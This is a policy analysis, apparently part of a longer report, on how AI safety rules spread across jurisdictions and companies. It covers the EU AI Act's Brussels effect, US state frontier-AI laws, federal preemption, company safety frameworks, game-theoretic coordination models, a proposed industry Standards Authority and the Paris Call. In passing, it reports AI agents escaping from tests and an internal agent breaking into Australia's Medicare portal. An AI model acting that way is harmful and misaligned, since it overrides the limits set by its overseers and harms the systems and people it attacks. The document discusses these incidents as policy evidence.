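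A competent regulator could still abuse its power. Trahan described the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and refuses the other. Anthropic was already fighting the government in court over its designation as a national security risk when the June order arrived, so people wondered whether officials had singled it out. Even if the officials acted in good faith, they had published no reasons that could prove it. Published criteria and court review would not stop every abuse, but they would let a company show a judge that a rival with the same test results had been treated differently.

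## How one government's standard reaches other countries and states

Britain and Australia both want rules for companies that train their models abroad. Most governments are in the same position, because a few American and Chinese firms build nearly all the leading models. These governments depend partly on rules made by others, since an EU or California law can change how a company treats customers elsewhere.

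### The conditions for a Brussels effect

The main theory of how this happens comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union could set standards for much of the world on its own, in fields such as privacy, competition and the environment. Her theory has five conditions:

- The regulator has a large market, so companies would rather obey than leave.
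- It has the expertise and legal powers to write rules and enforce them.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise companies that follow them abroad would change nothing.
- Whatever it regulates cannot easily move away. Bradford calls such targets inelastic. Consumers will not emigrate to escape a privacy law, but an investor can move money out of a country in seconds.
- Companies cannot cheaply separate what they do for this market from what they do elsewhere, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

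EU rules can spread de facto, when companies apply them to customers outside the EU, or de jure, when other lawmakers write similar rules. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), spread in both ways. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both effects from a law's own reach across borders. An American company that follows the AI Act when it serves French customers is just obeying a law that applies to it. It contributes to a de facto effect only if it gives customers in Ohio the same protection when no law requires it to.

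### A developer's choice in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit in a region that passes a new safety rule, and that complying there costs $100 million a year. The developer can leave the region and lose the profit. It can offer a compliant version only in that region, which adds the cost of running two versions. Or it can follow the rule everywhere, which adds the cost of applying it where governments don't require it.

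Here are the yearly costs for a rule on securing model weights and a rule on filtering chemistry questions:

| Rule | Two versions | One worldwide standard | Leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger security for weights | $100m + $400m = $500m | $100m + $50m = $150m | $1,000m | One worldwide standard |
| Stricter chemistry filter | $100m + $5m = $105m | $100m + $200m = $300m | $1,000m | Two versions |
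| Stronger security, demanded by a small country | $500m | $150m | $80m | Leaving |

Complying costs $100 million a year whether the developer keeps one version or two, so that cost does not affect the choice between them. The developer adopts a worldwide standard if separating the versions would cost more than extending the rule to everybody. The cost of complying does affect whether the developer stays in a region. If the security rule cost $1.2 billion a year instead, the developer would leave even the large region.

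Small countries can gain more influence over developers by acting together. If ten countries like the one in the last row passed the same security rule, leaving them all would cost the developer $800 million, while following the rule worldwide would cost $150 million. Lawmakers who copy a rule therefore make it more likely that companies will follow it everywhere.

### Which AI rules are hard to confine

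A rule about how a developer trains a model is hard to confine to one region, because a developer that wanted to obey it only in Europe would have to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, call this "early forking", which means changing a fundamental feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology. Security rules are similarly hard to confine, because guarding a model's weights closely in Frankfurt achieves little if a thief can copy them from a server in Texas. Rules on internal use also tend to apply to a whole company, since its researchers usually share the same models and systems. Published documents spread most easily, because anyone can read a safety framework that a company wrote for California.

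Companies can easily vary filters by country because filters run separately from the model. Anthropic already sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, and blocks different requests on each. Release dates are just as easy to vary. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU for another two months. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT that spring, OpenAI blocked Italian users and kept serving users elsewhere.

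A rule's wording also affects whom it reaches. The US order against Claude Fable 5 restricted users by nationality rather than location, so Anthropic could not limit the order's effects to foreigners.

Companies divide their markets when they can, even under the GDPR. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted the connections to companies that track users. The sites made 50.5% fewer such connections when visited from Germany or Spain than from outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law mainly protects Europeans, as a "Brussels shield", and has a moderate effect on everyone else.

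As with tracking, a developer might give Europeans the strictest filters for dangerous requests and sell a version with looser filters elsewhere. That would do little to protect Europeans from an attack planned by someone outside Europe.

### The 2022 forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI Act to spread both de facto, with companies following its rules outside the EU, and de jure, with other governments adopting similar laws. They made these forecasts when the Act was still a draft, three months before ChatGPT appeared.

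| Forecast in 2022 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will sell some EU-compliant products elsewhere, especially for "high-risk" uses such as medical devices and managing workers | Little evidence yet; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules |
| The Act may gain rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products depend | It did, and those duties began in August 2025 |
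| Other governments will copy parts of the Act, China more probably than the United States | A few did, but China mostly kept to its own approach |
| The US is unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU, so a "Washington effect" is unlikely | Congress has passed no such law, but one US order cut off Fable 5 worldwide for 18 days |
| Californian rules might influence federal law | A draft bill in Congress in June 2026 drew on the state laws |

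Their account of companies' incentives has held up better than their forecast about governments. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, from the same year, made a more cautious forecast that has been closer to the record so far. It predicted that the Act would have a large influence on some online platforms but would otherwise shape international regulation "only moderately".

*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) argues that governments may prefer to try their own approaches to AI, watch each other's results and copy selectively, because nobody yet knows which rules work. Privacy regulators faced less uncertainty, since they could build on decades of law about a familiar problem. Crum also points out that the EU's AI Act is mostly procedural and leaves much open, which makes it a poor template. His theory allows for some convergence once there is evidence of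 what works, but it does not assume that others will copy the EU.

### Companies that cite the EU's AI Act

The most widely reported evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is a count of companies that mention the EU AI Act. Hajdari reported in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Euronews, July 2026) that 47% of these companies had their headquarters outside the EU. Of those non-EU companies, 35% were American, the largest share of any country.

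The figures come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies. The foundation chose mainly large firms, giving more weight to industries where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights. A language model read each company's public documents and filled in a questionnaire, recording an answer only where the text was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

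The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies, about 386, said they followed any AI governance framework. (The foundation also gives 28.7% for this, but 13% fits its other figures.) Of those 386, 53% cited the Act, or about 205 firms, and 47% of these, about 96, were from outside the EU. The sample includes at least 2,296 companies from outside the EU, so at most about 4% of them cited the Act. Still, firms that named a framework cited the Act far more often than the most cited American one, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which 12% cited.

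Many of the non-EU firms are legally obliged to follow the Act, although Euronews introduced them as having no such obligation. As the article later explains, the Act covers foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. Nearly 40% of the non-EU firms are technology companies, and many of those presumably have European customers. The study therefore cannot separate companies that chose the Act as a worldwide standard from companies that have to obey it in Europe.

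Citing a law is also much easier than changing a product. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article that is otherwise hopeful about the study, cautions that "Influence is not the same as impact." A company that uses AI to screen job applicants could name the Act in its annual report, set up a committee and write a policy without changing how its software screens applicants in Texas. The foundation's other results suggest that such gaps are common. About 40% of all the companies reported that a board or committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy of having humans oversee AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. Some firms may do more than they publish, so these figures are probably too low, but they provide no evidence that companies' practices now match their policies.

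Most of the companies in the study use AI but do not build frontier models, so their disclosures are weak evidence about frontier safety. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined model developers' privacy policies and found that they still used the GDPR's terms, while the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the Act. However, privacy policies are unlikely to mention safety rules, and the Act's duties for these developers had only just begun.

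A better test would use Yu and colleagues' method. Researchers could send a model the same dangerous requests from ten countries and compare how often it refused in each, or compare each model's release dates and safeguards inside and outside the EU. That would show whether the law had changed a product and for which users.

### Few governments have copied the Act

Vietnam is the clearest case of imitation. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU does. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam’s First Standalone AI Law* calls it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". Peru has passed laws that resemble the EU's AI Act, and Norway, which is in the EU's single market but not the EU, is adopting the Act itself. Brazil's Senate approved an EU-style bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not passed it by May 2026. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act*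 expected the presidential election to delay the bill until 2027 if it did not pass by August.

Other governments have borrowed the EU's vocabulary but set weaker rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses the terms risk and transparency. According to CEPA, a think tank on European policy, the Korean law omits the EU's heavy checks before launch and caps fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

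CEPA found that Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches than the EU. Canada seemed likely to copy the EU for years, but its bill died in parliament, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*. China regulates AI heavily but, according to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, has largely followed its own path.

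CEPA's explanations are that the Act is complicated, that it makes companies pay for compliance before they can sell anything, and that many governments see more benefit than danger in AI. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could erode its credibility as a setter of norms. Foreign legislatures also have little reason to copy rules that the EU is postponing.

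Copying another government's AI rules may do little for frontier safety. Vietnam and Brazil took up the EU's idea of sorting AI systems by risk, which helps with problems such as biased hiring software but does much less about stolen model weights or agents that escape from a test. The rules that address those dangers have spread mainly between American states.

### California, New York and Illinois

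After California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, state legislators changed their approach. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the three most significant bills that followed, in California, New York and Michigan, and found that they emphasized transparency more and liability less. All three would have required developers to publish safety protocols.

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had by then passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, with its own definitions and duties. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which appeared in January 2026 and became law in March, brought New York's law into line with California's. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", after California's capital.

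De jure spread, in which one government writes another's standard into its own law, lowered New York's standard. The state gave up its ban on unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In return, it kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office.

If Hochul would otherwise have signed the original bill, California's example led New York to give up the only legal limit on risk that any state had passed. But if she would have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the example gave New York a weaker law instead of none. Her complaints about the original bill make a veto plausible, though SB 53 also made it easier for her to demand a rewrite by giving her a finished text to ask for instead.

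Illinois raised the standard when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the law's definitions are nearly identical to those in the two earlier laws, but it adds the outside audits that campaigners had failed to get into either. Because legislators could reuse text that companies already accepted, the debate could focus on the audit requirement.

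| Step | What the public gained | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| From SB 1047 to SB 53 | A law in force, with published frameworks and incident reports | A duty of reasonable care and a required ability to shut models down |
| From the original RAISE Act to the amended one | Common definitions and an oversight office | The ban on unreasonable risk, and larger fines |
| From New York to Illinois | Annual outside audits from 2028 | Nothing that was already in force |

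Illinois's SB 315 did not restore what the first two steps had removed. Akerman, a law firm, compares it to securities law, which makes companies disclose their risks but does not let the state decide which investments are good. All three states identify frontier models by the same amount of training computation and let developers set their own thresholds, so a model that one law misses will probably be missed by the other two.

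These laws should spread de facto more easily than the EU's rules for AI products, because a framework that a company publishes for California can be read anywhere. Many leading developers also have their headquarters in California, which would make leaving that market unusually hard. An identical law in another state requires almost no extra work from a company that already complies in California, but for the same reason it adds little protection beyond another attorney general who can sue.

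### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI wants this convergence to continue, within limits. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Congress did not do so, and the company turned to the states. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the new strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they create a national standard in practice, instead of waiting for Congress to set one.

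In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) lists the elements he wants every state to share: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns against "policy creep" beyond these, and would leave managing major national security risks and carrying out highly technical reviews to federal experts rather than states.

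Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes the strategy as AI companies trying to sway their regulators. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a single set of mild rules, but it also backed the Illinois audits. If it had only wanted the weakest rule, it would have insisted on California's text. Its support for the audits surprised even Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, who said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that he was pleased.

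Anthropic has a different plan, which Terms.Law (2026) describes as a ratchet, with each state requiring more than the last. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, then supported stronger bills elsewhere, and by July 2026 it was backing a Massachusetts proposal that would require independent evaluators of catastrophic risk.

The two plans produce similar laws at first and then diverge. Suppose Massachusetts wants a stricter rule that developers cannot easily confine to one state. Under a ratchet, it can pass the rule, which then becomes the national standard in practice because a developer that satisfies the strictest state also satisfies the others. If states agree to mirror one another, Massachusetts has to persuade the rest first or drop the idea. Mirroring gives companies more certainty and spares them contradictory duties, but it turns a minimum into something close to a maximum. That is a problem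 because the shared text still contains no limit on risk, and states need some freedom to add one.

### The threat of federal preemption

Congress could pass a law that overrides state AI safety laws, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not, and only a ceiling would stop states from adopting increasingly strict standards.

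The Trump administration first tried to ban state AI rules through a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban in July 2025. In December 2025 the president signed an order that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to withdraw or narrow legislation, but did not stop California, New York or Illinois. Colorado's law had been one of the few American examples of EU influence, so the order also weakened the Brussels effect.

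On 4 June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports. In exchange, it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and had a federal body license the auditors. Its audit requirements were stricter than any state's. But if Congress had passed it that summer, no state could have tried anything stronger until mid-2029, more than a year after Illinois's audits are due to begin.

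Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two main proposals now in Congress.

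*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard is now possible. The best federal standard would be a floor that includes the Illinois audits. If Congress insists on a ceiling, it should at least set a risk limit, since states could no longer set their own.

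### Where a standard stops spreading

Market access gives a government little leverage over a developer that does not need its market. A laboratory with no European customers loses no sales there by ignoring EU rules, yet an agent running on its model can still attack a European hospital. The same problem arises with models that developers never sell. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI, so Australia could not have punished the company by refusing to buy the agent and could only have threatened sales of OpenAI's other products.

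Chinese developers answer first to the Chinese government, whose rules for generative AI require companies to register, carry out safety checks and label what their models produce. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes a system in which private firms serve the state's objectives, and a company in that position will not adopt a Californian safety framework just to simplify its paperwork. A Chinese company that wants European customers has more reason to comply with European rules, though it may do so only for those customers.

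Open weights weaken the theory further, because a model can reach a country without its developer doing business there. In 2024, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable, Meta did not license its Llama 3.2 vision models to individuals and companies based in the EU. Law-abiding Europeans lost access, but the model did not change for anyone else. A licence also cannot stop a criminal from downloading a copy.

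Delayed regional releases also limit how far rules on hosted models spread. A developer can launch first where the rules are loosest and use the delay to press the stricter government for concessions. The delay has some safety value, since Europeans can learn from early failures elsewhere. But if the model helps attackers, they can use it as soon as it launches anywhere.

All of these calculations depend on enforcement. In the worked example, the developer complies because it expects to lose its market otherwise. Suppose it instead faces a 10% chance each year of a $300 million fine. The expected cost of ignoring the rule is then $30 million a year, much less than the $100 million cost of complying. A careful company might still comply to protect its reputation, but a rule that companies can profitably ignore at home will not change what they do abroad.

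The EU's early record of getting developers to comply is poor. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish summaries of their training data, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. In that period some published only a paragraph or two, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. When the Commission gained the power to fine, researchers found 39 summaries, many of them incomplete, and another 20 were missing (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). These summaries mostly concern copyright and privacy, and the Commission has had this power for only four months, which is too short to judge a regulator. But a summary of training data costs far less than a secure data centre, so developers that don't publish the summary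 are unlikely to build the data centre until the Commission starts issuing fines.

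## How one developer's standard reaches its competitors

Developers pick up safety rules from each other. By December 2025, eleven developers had followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. A developer might do this because a rival's framework gives it a template, because its staff, customers or insurers want one, because it has promised to do so jointly with other companies, or because a law is about to require it.

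### What later developers copied

Some of the borrowing shows in the wording of the twelve frameworks, from which METR collected extracts. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft, which wrote its framework later, uses the same label for a model that gives an expert meaningful help in developing "a highly dangerous novel threat". Both also have a level called High for models that help people with a basic scientific education make a known weapon. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon call their main thresholds "critical" too.

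METR checked each framework for nine elements. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first three companies to publish, contain all nine. Later developers were more selective:

| Element | How many of the nine later frameworks include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 9 |
| Some form of oversight | 9 |
| A process for updating the framework | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 8 |
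| Capability thresholds | 6 |
| Conditions for halting release | 6 |
| Timing of evaluations | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability | 4 |

Only Meta, Microsoft and G42 included every element, while Cohere included four. The elements companies included least often are those most likely to delay a product, since a thorough test may show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a halt stops work altogether. Weight security is an exception because almost every company mentions it even though it is expensive, but a company can mention security without spending much on it.

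The similarities may come from a common source rather than imitation, since METR had proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. The timing also suggests that the Seoul summit of May 2024 mattered more than Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before or around the summit, and the other nine companies published theirs after it.

Companies may also copy each other's retreats, such as the weakening of earlier commitments to pause.

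### Staff, customers and insurers

Researchers have some power over their employers because they are hard to replace. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a former Google DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai, gave a similar warning days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports these warnings alongside OpenAI's confirmation that it was discussing common standards with its two main rivals. The resignations may have made the talks more urgent, but they probably did not prompt them, since the talks grew out of a proposal from July. Resigning also has a drawback for safety, because the most worried people lose their influence inside the company.

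Customers and insurers have had less visible effect. A bank buying an AI system has good reason to ask whether it will leak the bank's data, but less reason to pay extra for a safeguard that protects strangers from a biological attack. Insurers could offer developers a discount for rehearsing a shutdown, as they do for buildings with sprinklers, but they have little data on how much rehearsals reduce losses, which they would need to set the discount.

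### Joint promises and law

Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. This joint promise seems to have produced more frameworks than imitation alone, but at least eight of the twenty companies had still not published one by December 2025.

Legislators then wrote parts of the companies' frameworks into law, as California did in SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic had dropped a similar promise in March 2025, a few months before the EU finished the Code. Once a legal code includes a company's good idea, the company can no longer remove it by editing its own policy.

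### A game between two companies

Whether a safeguard spreads depends on what it costs a company to keep it when a rival does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equal companies are deciding whether to test each new model for an extra month, which would cost each company $30 million a year. If only one does it, customers worth $20 million a year move to the faster rival. Each company's testing also prevents accidents, which saves it and its rival $20 million a year each, because an accident at either company would bring restrictions on both.

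If both companies test, each gains 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. A company that tests alone gets 20 − 30 − 20 = −30, while its rival gets 20 + 20 = 40. Here are Company A's results in millions of dollars a year, compared with what it would get if neither company tested:

| | Company B tests | Company B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests** | 10 | −30 |
| **Company A doesn't** | 40 | 0 |

Company A does $30 million better by skipping the tests, whatever Company B does. The same is true for Company B, so both skip the tests and get $0, although both would prefer the $10 million they would each get if both ran them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

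A company in this position drops a safeguard whenever it costs more, including lost business, than the company itself saves from avoided accidents. A sensible company still adopts cheap safeguards, even if its rival is careless. For example, checking that a test network is offline costs very little and delays nobody.

The choice changes if being the only careless company is expensive. Suppose that a company that skips the tests while its rival does them loses $50 million a year, because some customers avoid it and some researchers leave. Its result falls from 40 to −10:

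| | Company B tests | Company B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests** | 10 | −30 |
| **Company A doesn't** | −10 | 0 |

Company A is now better off testing if Company B tests, and skipping the tests if Company B skips them. Both companies testing is stable, but so is neither testing, and they may keep skipping the tests because neither wants to go first.

Company A also has to guess what Company B will do. Let *p* be the chance that Company B tests and *d* the chance that outsiders find out if Company A doesn't. Skipping the tests saves Company A $30 million but brings an expected loss of 50 × *p* × *d*. Company A should therefore test only if

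*p* × *d* > 30 / 50 = 0.6

If Company A is 80% sure that its rival will run the safety tests, and outsiders would catch 70% of lapses, the product of the two probabilities is 0.56, which is too low for Company A to run the tests itself. If outsiders would catch 80% of lapses, the product rises to 0.64, and Company A runs them. Verification raises both probabilities, because it makes each company surer that the other is testing and more likely to be caught if it doesn't test.

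In the first game, verification alone is not enough, because nobody punishes the careless company. The two companies could still agree that each will test for as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains $30 million in the first year, then loses $10 million a year once its rival notices and stops testing too. Cheating pays if the company expects the race to end within about three years of being caught, and some AI developers expect something like that.

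A law can add a fine that applies whatever the rival does, but the expected fine has to exceed $30 million. If regulators catch 10% of lapses, the fine must be more than $300 million. If audits raise that rate to 60%, the threshold falls to $50 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would barely affect the decision.

These payoffs leave out harm to everyone else. If the tests cost $50 million, each company would lose $10 million when both did them, and the two would agree to stop, even if the tests saved the public a billion dollars. Coordination between companies can't solve that problem, so somebody outside the industry has to require the tests.

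### How one retreat can justify the next

OpenAI and Anthropic let some of their obligations depend on what rivals do. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 99%, 98% and 80% of attempts at misuse. The first two may weaken theirs as long as they remain more protective than some rival. The first company cites the third company's 80% and drops to 85%, and the second then cites the first company's 85% and drops to 86%. Neither has broken a promise, but the first now lets through fifteen times as many attempts and the second seven times as many.

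OpenAI's actual clause has conditions, including a public acknowledgement, that should slow such a chain. Anthropic's promise to try to match better safeguards at reasonable cost could even raise standards. But only a minimum that no company can waive, such as a legal requirement to stop 95% of attempts, would reliably keep standards from falling.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent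 technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would provide most of its money.

Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. Hassabis hoped it could start work before the end of the year.

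Several rivals supported Hassabis' idea for AI standards, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body when Amodei publicly called on 12 September for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

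On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to proceed without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that a draft White House order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the White House told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

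The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, but some members thought the centre lacked the resources for the job.

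In late September SAFA was still a plan, without settled members or a chief executive. Its target date was the end of 2026 or early 2027. The companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December, so they may have to choose them before SAFA has decided what an auditor should know.

### How SAFA differs from FINRA

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that a FINRA-style body's success would depend on its design. The September plan leaves out much of what gives FINRA its power.

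| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not set out |
| Government supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties | None planned |

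A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, but a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models and would lose only some reputation. SAFA could make companies surer of each other's compliance and make lapses easier to detect. That would help with safeguards that companies will keep if their rivals do, but it could do little about safeguards that a company would rather drop whatever its rivals did.

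Losing federal supervision also makes a coordinated slowdown legally riskier. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Courts have shielded some securities self-regulators' rules from this law partly because the SEC supervises those bodies, and SAFA would have no such supervisor.

FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business that FINRA said was outside its authority. Similarly, an AI standards body that examined only models awaiting release would not have examined the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which was never going to be released.

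### Expertise or a cartel

The best argument for SAFA is that it could start soon. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. An industry-funded body could pay for scarce experts and the computing power that large tests need, as Hassabis argued in July. Common standards for incident reports and auditor qualifications would be useful even without penalties, and a later law could make them compulsory.

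Critics doubt that the companies should write their own rules. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

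Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, but so do the three companies. If certification cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% from one with $100 million. Some requirements could shut out open-weight developers altogether. For example, if SAFA required developers to monitor every user, a developer that had published its model's weights could not comply.

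SAFA would reduce this problem if it assessed only models above a threshold of dangerous capability and charged fees in proportion to revenue. But SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its founders could set the threshold at a level that hurts a competitor. Hassabis's idea of giving open-source developers seats on the board would help, and so would a government body that could reject unfair rules. Leaving Meta out of the first round avoids burdening one open-weight developer, but it leaves the members with a large competitor that doesn't have to follow their rules.

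### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, involves more companies and several governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories. The list stayed open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine countries, including Britain and Japan.

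Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers the stages at which agents broke out of tests in 2026. Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company that refuses an evaluator can say the evaluation was not appropriate. They acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models but do not promise any particular protection. They will only explore whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help.

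*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. At the Seoul summit, companies had at least promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

The United States took part in the Paris discussions but did not sign, and neither did China. Google, Meta and xAI had made commitments at Seoul but were missing from the Paris list, as Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) points out. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all four of the main efforts:

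| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | SAFA talks | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, through SpaceX | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

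A signature is also weak evidence of what a company will do. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found in its summer 2026 review that the company still had not done so. Mistral signed the Paris Call in November.
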